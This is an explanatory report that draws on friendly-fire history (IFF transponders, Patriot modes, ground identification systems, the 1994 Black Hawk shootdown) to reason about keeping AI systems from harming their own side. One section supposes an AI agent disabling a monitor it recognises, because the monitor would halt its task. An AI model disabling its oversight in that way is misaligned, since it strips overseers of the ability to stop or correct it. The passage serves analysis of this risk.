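# Lessons from friendly-fire investigations for keeping AI systems from harming their own side

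## What friendly fire is and how it is investigated

Friendly fire, or fratricide, occurs when a force trying to hit an enemy attacks its own or allied personnel or equipment. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes a case from November 1758 in which two British detachments, one of them under George Washington, met in fog at dusk near Loyalhanna, Pennsylvania. They mistook each other for French and opened fire, killing between 13 and 40 men. More recently, *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counts at least four American fighter jets lost to apparent friendly fire in nine months of war with Iran, three to Kuwaiti air defences and one to another American aircraft.

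Some of the weapons involved in friendly-fire incidents were highly automated long before today's AI. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the American Patriot air-defence missile, in service since 1984, as among the first tactical weapons able to apply lethal force with little direct human oversight. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had followed the system for more than 35 years. The inquiries into what went wrong with Patriot and other weapons are therefore evidence on the newer problem of how to keep AI systems from harming their own side. A system's own side is the people, forces, equipment and organisation it exists to serve, including those who oversee the system.

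### Where the definition stops

The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), the instruction that governs military accident inquiries, gives the formal American definition of friendly fire. The definition covers cases in which US or friendly forces, while fighting an enemy or firing at "what is thought to be a hostile force", mistakenly or accidentally kill or wound their own troops, allied troops, or the officials, contractors and volunteers working alongside them. It also includes incidents that damage only equipment.

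A tighter Army definition from 1991, which Steinweg adopted in *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* (1994), requires an intent to kill the enemy or destroy his equipment, and an unintended death or injury on the friendly side. The intent requirement excludes weapon explosions, misfires, training accidents and self-inflicted wounds, all of which older casualty records had mixed in. The definition also excludes deliberate killing of one's own side, which soldiers call "fragging" and military law treats as premeditated murder, according to the military news site We Are The Mighty. Journalists use "friendly fire" more loosely. Abraham's list includes the Iranian support ship Konarak, which an Iranian warship struck during an exercise in 2020, killing 19 sailors. Under the 1991 definition, that was a training accident.

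On 6 December 2026 the Pentagon abandoned the term "friendly fire". *Pentagon Drops Term 'Friendly Fire' After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (Frank, 2026) quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who announced that "incorrect targeting" would replace it to describe "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units". Parnell's description omits the intended enemy, which is essential to the older definitions. The new phrase also poorly describes cases where a crew aims a shell correctly at the enemy but it falls short. "Friendly fire" is more exact and is the term used in the older literature.

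### How common it is

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 per cent. The share falls to about 17 per cent when the wounded are included, which is the figure *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (Garamone, 1999) gives.

Friendly fire's share of deaths depends on which deaths are counted, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows. Between 21 March and 30 April, friendly fire caused 6 of 33 British deaths (18 per cent) and 19 of 139 American deaths (14 per cent). Those totals include accidents, which killed 17 British and 30 American personnel. Without the accidents, and without one natural and one unconfirmed British death, friendly fire accounts for 6 of 14 British deaths (43 per cent) and 19 of 109 American deaths (17 per cent). The numbers are so small that a single event changes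 the percentages considerably, and two of the six British personnel killed by friendly fire were the crew of one aircraft.

Steinweg describes three ways of presenting the friendly-fire rate and warns that writers often treat them as comparable. The first, which is traditional, divides friendly-fire casualties by all casualties on the same side. The second divides them by enemy casualties, and the third is the raw count. For 1991 the traditional ratio is 35/148, or 24 per cent, while dividing by the 20,000 or more enemy dead gives less than 0.2 per cent.

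Each ratio has a defect. The traditional one rises when the enemy does badly: had Iraqi forces killed three times as many Americans, the same 35 deaths would have made up 9 per cent of the total. Dividing by enemy losses is unreliable because the data are poor. One Korean War study that Steinweg cites produced estimates of enemy to friendly casualties ranging from 3:1 to 1:1. This method also counts enemy soldiers whom bombers killed 200 miles behind the front, where no friendly ground unit was shooting at them. The Office of Technology Assessment thought enemy losses the better yardstick in a war between equals, where relative attrition helps decide the winner, and own losses the better one where victory is fairly safe and the main uncertainty is how many of one's own troops will die. Most recent American wars have been of the second kind.

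The usual estimate for older wars was that friendly fire caused 2 per cent of casualties. That figure comes from Charles Shrader's 1982 study of 269 incidents, and Shrader acknowledged that the true number might be much higher. Steinweg reviewed medical surveys and official medical reports from twentieth-century wars and estimated 10 to 15 per cent. In the American expedition into Mexico of 1916–17, for instance, Army doctors recorded 4 men per 1,000 shot by their own guards, compared with a total casualty rate of 41 per 1,000. Sa'adah (1992), writing in *Friendly Fire* from the Army Surgeon General's office, called the 2 per cent figure nonsense and estimated that the real rate was five, possibly ten, times as high.

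The critics have the better case, because the Army's way of recording deaths tended to miss friendly fire. The Army had no clear reporting requirement before 1985. During the Vietnam War, its regulation led clerks to file friendly-fire deaths as killed in action or as the result of hostile fire. The medical staff who first recorded a wound worked far from where it happened and did not ask who had fired. In 1991, by contrast, friendly fire was easier to identify because American tank shells left traces of depleted uranium that no other army's shells would have left. It is much less certain how far the older rate was above 2 per cent, since the surveys cover only a small part of each war.

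The weapons involved have also changed. Air and artillery support caused almost 75 per cent of friendly-fire incidents in earlier twentieth-century wars, according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned (1992), but American artillery caused none in the 1991 Gulf War.

### From detection to firing

A shot at a target comes at the end of a sequence that may last only seconds. First, a sensor or a person detects something. In an air-defence system, software then opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and assigned identity. Classification narrows down what the object is. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of a blob in a tank's thermal sight, which may be a warm rock or a vehicle. A vehicle may be wheeled or tracked, and a tracked vehicle may be a tank or a troop carrier. Identification determines whose it is, which is harder when allies and enemies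 drive the same models. Someone or something then decides whether to attack. Even a clearly hostile aircraft may be out of range or less urgent than another. The final step is firing. Most friendly fire happens because the crew aims at the wrong thing, since mechanical failure is rare and modern weapons nearly always go where they are aimed.

Correct information at any step can stop the sequence. It may come from general knowledge of where friendly units are or from a direct check on the object. Combat identification combines the two well enough to decide whether to fire. In one computer simulation of land combat cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, giving the forces either perfect knowledge of the battlefield or perfect identification equipment eliminated fratricide. Two vendors can therefore each truthfully promise to prevent 75 per cent of incidents, but an army that buys both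 products cannot add the figures together, because the products would prevent many of the same incidents.

Rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against what a force may fire, guide a crew facing a doubtful target. They weigh the harm of killing a friend, K, against the harm of letting an enemy through, L. If p is the probability that the target is hostile, firing is the lesser evil when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × K, which means when p exceeds K/(K + L). Losing an aircraft carrier would be a huge single loss, so L is large, the threshold is low, and in wartime the US Navy presumes that an unidentified aircraft approaching a carrier is hostile. Fighters defending a wide area have other defences behind them, so L is smaller, and they presume that an unidentified aircraft is friendly until they have positive evidence otherwise. Fear also lowers the threshold, so a crew that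 believes it is about to die will tend to shoot unless it has strong evidence that the target is not hostile.

### What an IFF reply proves

The most direct way to check whether an aircraft is friendly is IFF (identification friend or foe). The shooter's equipment sends a coded radio question, and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply. An enemy should not be able to produce the right reply, so a correct one is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

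A target that does not answer an identification query may be an enemy, but it may also be an airliner without the military codes, an ally with different equipment, or a friend whose transponder is broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that question-and-answer systems can sort targets into friends and unknowns, but that identifying the enemies among the unknowns requires other evidence.

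In a made-up example, 1,000 aircraft cross a defended area, 990 of them friendly and 10 hostile, and 2 per cent of the friendly transponders fail. About 20 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones stay silent, so two in three silent aircraft are friendly. That proportion rises as a side wins control of the air, because fewer enemy aircraft remain. In 1991, coalition air forces used their air superiority to impose very restrictive rules of engagement, and they lost no aircraft to friendly fire. Where the rules treat an unknown aircraft as hostile, a failed transponder can be enough to get a friendly crew killed. Newer IFF systems have made replies harder to forge, but a missing reply still doesn't establish that an aircraft is hostile. The same problem recurs in most of the aircraft cases from 1994 onwards.

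### Approval and veto

After a machine classifies a target, a person usually has one of two kinds of control over whether it fires, and Patriot allows both. In semi-automatic mode, Hawley explains, the system fires only if the operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) call these management by consent and management by exception. If the operator does nothing, through doubt, distraction or lack of time, the system will fire only under management by exception.

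American policy makes a similar distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes three categories in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon, with a human "in the loop", engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the operator can monitor and halt the engagement. A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. These labels describe how a force uses a weapon as much as how engineers built it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly run the whole mission by itself, although the company's chief executive says its operator still makes the final decision. In 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive, so the wording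 may change.

A veto is hard to use well. Supervisory control, the work of watching an automated system and stepping in when it errs, demands long vigilance and an independent picture of events, and Hawley considers humans very poor at both. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of how the manual describes it. Approval can also become a formality if the operator sees only what the machine shows and has no time to question it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, so that the operator does not become a rubber stamp. The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems. Patriot does this kind of work against ballistic missiles, where the pressure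 to let the machine decide is greatest.

### Who investigates, and what they may publish

The Department of Defense requires a legal investigation of every incident that meets its definition of friendly fire, to establish the facts and preserve evidence for lawsuits, claims, discipline and public release. The regional commander decides which service's regulations apply, so these investigations go by different names. One example is the command investigation in the Navy or Marine Corps. Semper Admin's *DODI 6055.07* notes that Marine safety investigators work alongside it.

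A safety investigation exists only to prevent the next accident, and it must have its own investigators. In a friendly-fire case, they may promise a witness confidentiality, but the promise must be explicit and on record, and they may not offer it routinely to all witnesses. It covers only what the witness tells them. If the witness repeats the story to the legal inquiry, that account is not protected. The safety board's findings, analysis, list of causes and recommendations are privileged, and the department may use them only to prevent mishaps. Safety investigators do share factual material with the other inquiries, and the department can generally release an animation made from raw flight-recorder data after checking it for secrets. If evidence emerges of a crime that helped cause the incident, the safety team stops, preserves the evidence and alerts the authority that appointed it, which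 decides whether the team may continue. In a joint inquiry with an ally that would not protect the American portions in the same way, US investigators may not promise any confidentiality.

The public record is therefore lopsided. Witnesses have the most reason to be frank with the safety board, but its analysis is kept internal, and outsiders mostly read inquiries whose evidence could end someone's career. Outside audits partly make up for this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the Air Force's investigation of a 1994 helicopter shootdown and published its own account. Auditors can check whether the first investigators asked the right questions, but they start later and rely largely on evidence that others collected.

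All of these inquiries start from a known outcome and reason backwards, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. Hawley describes an example from 2003, when a Patriot unit reacting to a false missile track shot down a US Navy F-18. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer directing the engagement because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this obvious hindsight bias, since the crew had done what the Army trained it to do and probably never knew that an F-18 was there. Hawley is not a neutral witness, as he has argued against relying on the automatic mode since 1992. But he wrote that early warning eleven years before the shootdowns, so hindsight cannot have influenced it, and a senior specialist on the investigating team said it had predicted everything that happened. The warning concerned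 training and trust in the machine, where failings were foreseeable in a way that one officer's choice in a few seconds was not.

### Two ways to harm one's own side

An autonomous system could harm its own side through misidentification, by acting on a false belief about what the target is. It could also do so through obstacle removal, by correctly identifying a person or a piece of equipment and acting against that person or equipment for being in the way of a goal. For example, an AI agent (a model that takes actions over many steps with limited human direction) might disable a monitor that it recognises as a monitor, because the monitor would halt its task. The likely targets of obstacle removal are the system's oversight infrastructure, which consists of the people, communication links, monitors, permissions and stop controls through which humans supervise it.

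A simple test for telling the two apart is whether the system would still act if it were given the correct identity of its target. If it would hold back, the fault lay in identification, and better sensors, IFF or shared maps could have helped. If it would still act, that equipment would not help, because it would only supply information the system already has.

Misidentification in this sense covers more than failing to recognise a vehicle in a gunsight. Poor coordination can also cause it, because a gunner who has not been told that a friendly patrol has moved holds a false belief about who is in front of the gun. An Army breakdown of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, lists the two separately, with target misidentification at 26 per cent and poor coordination at 45 per cent.

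The military cases are evidence about misidentification. They bear on obstacle removal only by analogy, since friendly fire by definition involves someone trying to hit an enemy. The nearest human counterpart to obstacle removal is fragging, the deliberate killing of a fellow soldier. The analogy is closest for supervision, because a veto that arrives too late fails regardless of why the machine acted. It is weakest for motive, since we can learn nothing about motive from a Patriot battery. Some cases would involve both misidentification and obstacle removal. For example, a weapon that ignored a genuine order to stop because it misidentified the order as an enemy forgery would be defeating its own oversight by mistake.

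## Equipment for identifying friendly forces, from 1940 to the present

Radar created the modern problem of telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. It let defenders detect aircraft at night, through cloud and far beyond visual range, but every aircraft looked the same on the screen. In September 1939, during Britain's first week at war, RAF fighters shot down two of their own in an incident later called the Battle of Barking Creek.

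Engineers had already tried to make friendly blips look different on radar. In 1937, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the British ran an antenna wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft and used a cam to open and close a switch in the middle of the wire. This changed how strongly the aircraft reflected radar, so its blip pulsed in a known rhythm. This worked for one aircraft at a time, but in a group the switches ran out of step and the pulses blurred together. In 1939 the US Navy got a similar effect by rotating a set of metal rods above a destroyer, a method an enemy could easily have copied.

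The first transponders, the British Mark I and Mark II, sent back a pulse of their own whenever a radar signal reached them, which made the blip on the radar screen larger. The Mark I needed adjusting in flight and gave the right indication only about half the time. The Mark II entered wide use in late 1940 and covered more radar frequencies, but new radars kept arriving on new frequencies and no transponder could cover them all. The Mark III, the Allied standard from 1943, responded to signals from a separate transmitter, which used a band reserved for identification friend or foe (IFF) whatever frequency the radar used.

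Later sets added information to the reply. The Mark X of the early 1950s had several kinds of question, called modes, which differed in the gap between two pulses. Its reply originally had six time slots, each with or without a pulse, giving 64 combinations. An upgrade raised this to twelve slots and 4,096 combinations, enough to identify individual aircraft. By 1953 the American government had released the frequencies and formats for civilian use, and air traffic control still relies on them. But because any airliner could send these replies, they were weak evidence that an aircraft was a military friend. An enemy could also send the question and use the replies to locate aircraft. Work on an encrypted mode, Mode 4, began in 1954, and adding it to the Mark X produced the Mark XII.

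### One question and one reply

A Mode 4 exchange takes a fraction of a second, but it depends on preparations made hours earlier by people who may never meet.

1. **Loading the key.** The aircraft's ground crew and the shooter's crew each load the current secret key. On the Mark XII this meant working from printed keys and setting them mechanically. If one crew forgets, or loads the wrong day's key, two healthy sets cannot recognise each other.
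2. **Asking.** The radar detects an aircraft, and the interrogator sends a question in the same direction. The question consists of four timing pulses and up to 32 pulses of encrypted data. Jamming can drown it out.
3. **Receiving.** The transponder must have power, and the pilot must have left it on. Its antenna also needs a clear path to the shooter, which the aircraft's own wing or body can block in a turn.
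4. **Checking.** The transponder tests whether the question is valid and ignores it if not. This keeps an enemy from triggering replies, but a friendly shooter with the wrong key gets the same silence.
5. **Replying.** The transponder sends three pulses in all directions after one of 16 possible delays. If the key determines the correct delay, a blind guess succeeds once in 16 tries, and three guesses in a row succeed once in 4,096.
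6. **Matching.** The shooter's equipment uses the direction of the radar beam to work out which aircraft replied, and marks that track as friendly. When aircraft fly close together or their paths cross, the mark can end up on the wrong track.

If each step worked 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the full exchange would succeed about 94 times in 100. Asking again helps when the fault is temporary, such as a masked antenna, but not when a key is missing or a transponder is dead, because the second question fails for the same reason as the first.

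In crowded airspace, replies can also overlap. In the older, unencrypted modes, this happens when two aircraft in the same beam differ in distance by less than about 3 km. A reply lasts 20.3 microseconds, in which time radio waves travel about 6 km, but the limit is half that because the question and the reply both take longer to cover the distance to the farther aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment incorrectly put the limit at about 6 km.

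Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that during the Vietnam War they switched off their Mark XII sets as soon as they entered enemy airspace, fearing that a reply to any signal, even a friendly one, would reveal their position. Sets can also fail without the crew knowing. FlightGlobal (2004) reported an RAF finding that an undetected IFF failure was a major factor in the loss of a Tornado to an American Patriot missile in 2003. Mode 4 worked badly between Patriot and coalition aircraft that year.

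### Mark XV and Mode 5

The planned American replacement, the Mark XV, would have fixed many of these faults. Its sets would have generated new codes automatically, perhaps every second, so that an enemy could not record and reuse an interrogation signal. They would also have spread each pulse across many frequencies to resist jamming, and limited each reply to the power needed to cover the distance.

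The Pentagon cancelled the Mark XV identification system in December 1990 as its complexity and estimated cost grew. About 25,000 of the older Mark XII sets were still in use, and planners had forecast a need for at least 17,000 Mark XVs. The services could not have equipped every platform at the expected price. The Office of Technology Assessment questioned the value of a system too expensive for all friendly forces to carry.

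Mode 5, a modification of the Mark XII, brought back several of these ideas on a smaller scale. *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a 2009 assessment by the Pentagon's test office, describes two features meant to address Mode 4's weaknesses. The first is a special question for use just before firing, which a friendly transponder answers even if its Mode 5 system is in standby. The second is a random delay before each reply, which keeps the replies of neighbouring aircraft from distorting one another.

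The 2009 trial showed how hard it was to integrate the new mode. The Navy had scheduled a full operational test for July, with aircraft, ships and ground systems from all four services. The Air Force's F-15s were not ready, so the Navy downgraded the event to an assessment. Testers found false targets, tracks that swapped identities, reliability below the required level, and several incompatibilities with Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers. Swapped identities are especially dangerous because the display attaches a genuine, correctly encrypted reply to the wrong aircraft.

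Mode 5 has since become the standard encrypted mode for American and NATO forces, although Navy ships still had faults in their IFF software in 2024. Changing transponders takes decades because a ship, a fighter and an allied missile battery must all have working versions before any of them can rely on the new equipment.

### The 1991 losses on the ground

Ground forces entered the 1991 Gulf War with almost none of this equipment. American tanks did not even carry compasses, since magnetic ones do not work inside 60 tons of steel and gyroscopic ones had been expensive and unreliable. Crews therefore could not always report their own position, let alone recognise another vehicle.

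*Who Goes There*, a 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, reproduces the Pentagon's list of the incidents that killed the 35 Americans. Weapons on the ground killed 24 of them and aircraft killed 11. Nineteen died on 26 and 27 February, as armoured units advanced through darkness, rain and smoke. Twenty-eight were in vehicles, which gave some hope of a technical solution, because a vehicle can carry equipment that would burden a soldier on foot. American A-10 aircraft also killed nine British soldiers in their armoured vehicles.

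In one case, two American units were moving in parallel at night, separated by a low rise with Iraqi infantry between them. The Iraqis fired rocket-propelled grenades at the American infantry vehicles. American tank crews across the rise mistook the explosions for the gun flashes of Iraqi tanks and fired on their own side. In another case, a tank unit had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks when two more armoured vehicles appeared, heading the same way. Radio reports had indicated that all friendly vehicles were behind the unit. A gunner saw in the thermal sight that the vehicles had the hot wheels of American infantry vehicles, and called out to hold fire.

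Better identification equipment would have helped in only some friendly-fire cases. A RAND analysis cited in the 1993 study found 18 such cases in 83 mock battles at the Army's National Training Center. Half could have been prevented if the shooter had known where a neighbouring unit was, and another third if the shooter had known where individual stray vehicles were. In the remaining sixth, friendly and enemy vehicles were close together, and the shooter needed a device that could identify the target itself. In these battles, hits were scored by laser and the opposing force was highly skilled, so the proportions may not hold in war.

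Distance made mistakes more likely. An Army officer told Garamone in 1999, "Our weapons can kill at a greater range than we can identify a target." The study's chapter *Avoiding Fratricide* reports that errors in tank exercises became rarer as the range shortened, but rose sharply at very close range, where crews were fighting in a confused melee.

### Markers and the cancelled ground system

The Army first tried to make friendly vehicles easier to recognise. In the Gulf, crews marked them with an inverted V in tape or paint that showed up in infrared viewers. Small flashing beacons called Budd Lights were invisible to the naked eye but clearly visible through night-vision goggles. Anyone with goggles costing about $1,000 could see them, but American tank gunners could not, because their gun sights detected a longer infrared wavelength.

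The Thermal Identification Device marked a tank as friendly to gunners using thermal sights. It was a bent metal sheet, heated on one side and reflecting the cold sky on the other. A motor turned the sheet so that it appeared in the sight as a spot blinking between hot and cold. An enemy with a similar sight could also see the spot, and the tank's exhaust plume hid it from some angles. The Army planned to buy 300 devices, enough for one armoured brigade.

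For a more secure solution, the Army turned to the Battlefield Combat Identification System, which sent an encrypted question along the line of the gun in a narrow beam of millimetre radio waves. These waves pass through dust better than a laser does. A friendly vehicle with the same equipment replied. Trained tank crews fire within ten seconds of detecting a target, and good ones within six, so even a one-second check was a noticeable delay. The Army chose this approach after trials in the desert at Fort Bliss, Texas, where it could not test performance in fog, rain or forest.

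The Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned in 1993 that the Army might spend up to $100 million on 1,520 interim sets and later discard them. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (1995) estimated that the Army's and Navy's separate identification programmes could cost more than $4 billion, for equipment that could recognise only friendly forces with compatible sets. The technology seemed to work. According to Airforce Technology, the Army announced in 1995 that the ground system had met or exceeded its performance requirements.

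GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (2001) reported that the Army wanted 16,414 sets but had not provided the $918.5 million needed for them. That comes to about $56,000 per set. According to the Pentagon Inspector General's audit *Acquisition of the Battlefield Combat Identification System*, this price covered the life of the equipment to 2025. GAO also reported that the Army had committed $132.4 million by the end of fiscal 2000 and planned to spend another $86.5 million to finish development and buy 1,169 sets for one division.

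The first purchase would have covered 7 per cent of the planned total. If those vehicles had been scattered at random, two friendly vehicles that met would both have had the system only about once in 200 times (7 per cent of 7 per cent). Concentrating the sets in one division would have protected its vehicles from each other, but not from neighbouring units or most allies. The Marine Corps had declined an agreement to cooperate with the Army on battlefield identification, and the system still needed changes to meet a new NATO standard.

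The Army cancelled the system without equipping the wider force. Cost is the most convincing explanation, because the device had few other uses and did little until nearly everyone had it. Radios and navigation equipment, by contrast, helped a unit from the first day and reduced friendly fire as a side effect. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had also found "no crisis" in combat identification that called for extraordinary action.

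### What a shared map leaves out

Blue Force Tracker became the best-known product of that approach. Each equipped vehicle finds its position by satellite navigation and sends it over a satellite link, and a screen in each vehicle shows the others as blue symbols. American forces used it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They had fewer friendly-fire incidents than in 1991, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* reports that a senior American commander, Giambastiani, still listed fratricide prevention among the capabilities that "fell short of expectations".

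Commanders valued the map highly, according to *Force XXI Battle Command, Brigade and Below/Blue Force Tracker (FBCB2/BFT) Block I*, the Pentagon test office's assessment for 2004. The Army had cancelled the planned operational test when the test unit went to war, so evaluators relied partly on interviews with users in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army required an average of 500 hours between failures of an essential function, but the system averaged 346 hours on its own and only 96 to 113 with the radios and other government equipment it needed to operate. If failures occurred at a steady rate, around one vehicle in five with that equipment would have had one during 24 hours of continuous use. Backup systems often reduced the effect of these failures.

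The map shows only vehicles that carry the device. Allies without it, soldiers on foot and vehicles whose set has failed do not appear, and neither does the enemy, so an empty spot on the map may hold either side. The positions are also out of date by the time anyone sees them. A vehicle moving at 40 km/h covers more than 3 km in five minutes, so a symbol last updated five minutes ago may be on the wrong side of a hill or a front line. The map is therefore useful for planning a unit's movements, but it is dangerous to fire based on the map alone.

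The Office of Technology Assessment considered a scheme in which a tank's computer would calculate a target's position from its range and bearing and compare it with the reported positions of friendly forces. If a friend had reported from that position, the target might still be an enemy, because the system could be wrong by dozens of metres and the real friend might be behind a nearby clump of trees. If no friend had reported from there, the computer could treat the target as hostile, though the Office suggested further confirmation in case a friend's equipment had failed.

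### Slow delivery in Britain

Britain's experience shows that forces can go a long time without equipment that everyone agrees is valuable. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence* (2002) concluded that no purely technical solution existed and that the ministry had done no wide-ranging analysis of the problem in operations with allies. A replacement IFF system for aircraft and air defences was under way, but the ground system still lacked funds. Yet the need was greatest on the ground, as 46 per cent of the incidents in the ministry's database involved only ground units. According to the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence combat identification*, a summary of the same audit, British Army exercises suggested that about 12 per cent of ground engagements could involve friendly fire.

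Poor identification also makes weapons less useful, even when no friendly fire occurs. During NATO's 1999 campaign in Kosovo, British troops could fire their Rapier anti-aircraft missiles only in self-defence, for fear of shooting down allied aircraft. Public Finance's *How friendly fire puts weapons out of action* (2002) reports the ministry's estimate that Rapier operated at 25 per cent of its capability as a result.

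In August 2002 Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, complained that the Ministry of Defence had done little in the decade since the committee's first warning (Public Finance, *PAC attacks MoD over friendly-fire risks*, 2002). British troops were fighting in Iraq seven months later. The National Audit Office's 2006 follow-up, *Ministry of Defence progress in combat identification*, found better data, training and procedures, but judged progress in speeding up the work "mixed".

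The Public Accounts Committee was harsher in 2007. Its *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* found that over half of the identification equipment programmes had been delayed, deferred or changed in scope within four years. The main ground system had waited six years for allies to choose a compatible design, although the NZ Herald reported that a prototype had succeeded in September 2001. The committee asked for a limited national system if the allies could not agree, and warned that time lags would restrict the use of Blue Force Tracker for identifying targets. The committee also noted that the ministry had printed 60,000 identification reminder cards for the Iraq campaign, but supply problems kept them from the front-line troops.

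The ministry had a serious reason for waiting, since a purely British system would not have stopped an American pilot from firing on a British vehicle. But it would have covered one British tank firing on another, as happened outside Basra in March 2003, killing two soldiers.

Later attempts reused existing equipment. StrategyPage (2013) described "reverse IFF", in which an aircraft uses its Mode 5 equipment to query a small transponder on a ground vehicle. The method worked in tests, but after more than a decade of such efforts, no force had adopted any electronic device meant to protect ground troops from friendly fire.

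### Drones and image classifiers

Small drones have made it harder again to identify friendly aircraft. Mode 5 transponders are now light enough for some drones, but many small ones carry none. A transponder adds weight, cost and power consumption, and armies are reluctant to put secret keys in aircraft they expect to lose over enemy ground. A defender who sends an interrogation signal therefore gets no reply from a hostile quadcopter or from a friendly one without a transponder. Paint, tape and lights can help soldiers recognize a friendly drone at close range. The operator's control station can also share the drone's position over a network, if the radio link holds and the defender is on the same network.

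If a drone does not identify itself, the defender must recognise it from its appearance, movement or signals. These methods need no help from the target, so a shooter benefits from them even if no one else has the equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment described early forms for crewed aircraft, including radars that detect the characteristic flicker of turning engine blades. The flicker identifies only the engine, and the civilian Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport use the same one. Ownership is even harder to establish for drones, since both armies in Ukraine have flown the same Chinese commercial models.

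An image classifier, which is software trained on labelled pictures, has a similar limit. It scores each category it has learned and usually chooses the highest, so it may correctly identify a tank's model but not which side it belongs to. In the 1991 Gulf War, America's Syrian allies had the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqis. Distance, dust and an unfamiliar angle also hide the details the software needs to recognise a vehicle. Unless its designers allow the answer "unknown", it will assign an unfamiliar friendly vehicle to whichever learned category the vehicle most resembles.

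Test scores for such recognition methods also need careful reading, because the share of hostile labels that are wrong depends on the ratio of friends to enemies. In exercises before 1993, a few per cent of the targets these methods labelled hostile were friendly. Suppose the figure was 3 per cent on a range with equal numbers of friends and enemies. With nine friends for every enemy, the same equipment would be wrong in about 22 per cent of its hostile labels.

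Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If recognition and IFF each misjudge one friend in ten, only one in a hundred should fail both checks. But battle damage can both change an aircraft's appearance and knock out its transponder, so the real figure would be higher.

### When silence counts as hostile

A machine that treats anything not proved friendly as hostile can fire on a friend because of an unloaded key, a masked antenna, a late position report or an ally's lack of the device, even when the weapon's own sensors and software are working perfectly. A person following the same rule can make the same mistake, but may also notice evidence that the rule ignores, as the gunner who saw the hot wheels did in 1991. An autonomous system can do this only if its designers have given it access to such evidence and permission to hold fire because of it.

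Requiring positive proof that a target is hostile removes this dependence but can weaken defence against real enemies. Coalition aircraft escaped friendly fire in 1991 partly because Patriot batteries had standing orders not to fire at aircraft. Friendly pilots repeatedly strayed into Army air-defence areas unharmed, but the batteries contributed almost nothing to defence against aircraft. Some critics alleged that strict identification rules in the same war let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down an American jet, though the Pentagon believed a ground-launched missile was responsible.

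If a force accepts the riskier rule, it will learn little about the danger by testing the weapon against friendly units whose identification equipment is working and up to date. The trials need to include friendly targets with dead transponders, outdated position data or the previous day's cryptographic key, about as often as these faults occur in real units.

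## The two Black Hawk helicopters shot down over Iraq in 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and an American radar aircraft was controlling the airspace. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's investigation, cites an Air Force official's count of more than 130 mistakes.

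The operation had begun in April 1991 to protect Kurds from the Iraqi government. American and allied aircraft kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. Each day fighters searched the zone for hostile aircraft before anyone else was supposed to enter. An AWACS, an aircraft carrying a large radar and a team of controllers, circled over Turkey and directed air traffic. Army helicopters based in Turkey carried people and supplies to a coordination centre at Zakhu, just inside Iraq, and sometimes flew on to Kurdish villages. In three years and more than 50,000 flying hours, the operation had not had a major accident.

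### The interception

The helicopters entered the zone about an hour before the fighters, according to Leveson, Allen and Storey in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents* (2002). Their crews checked in with the AWACS controller for aircraft flying to and from the zone, then landed at Zakhu. Half an hour later they left for Irbil, deep inside the zone, carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. The crews reported their departure, and the controller restarted their track.

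The F-15s entered at about 10:20. By then the helicopters were flying among mountains, and their signals had faded from the AWACS screens. The computer kept moving their track forward at its last known speed and heading, but without the letter H that had marked it as a helicopter.

Two minutes later the lead fighter's radar detected something low and slow. An IFF check produced no friendly reply. The lead pilot reported the contact, and an AWACS controller answered that radar showed nothing there. A check in another IFF mode gave a friendly reply for about a second, then nothing. The pilot reported the contact again. This time the controller could see it too, but didn't say it might be friendly.

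The lead pilot flew past, checked a book of aircraft silhouettes and identified the two aircraft as Hinds, Soviet-built attack helicopters flown by Iraq. The wingman made a separate pass and called "tally two". The lead pilot told the AWACS that they were engaging, made one last IFF check and fired at the rear helicopter at about 10:30. The wingman then shot down the other.

### Missing flight times and mismatched radios

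The fighter pilots did not know that any friendly helicopters were in the zone. A daily order listed each flight's times and IFF codes, but the Black Hawks' entry was only "as required" because the Army could not fix their schedule in advance. The pilots knew the rule that no aircraft could enter before the fighters. Commanders had exempted the helicopters' frequent trips to Zakhu from that rule without telling the fighter pilots.

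The F-16 squadron had the missing information. Its planes sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters, so its leader had made sure to get the helicopter schedules. The F-15 squadron did not fly such missions, and its leader had not asked for the schedules.

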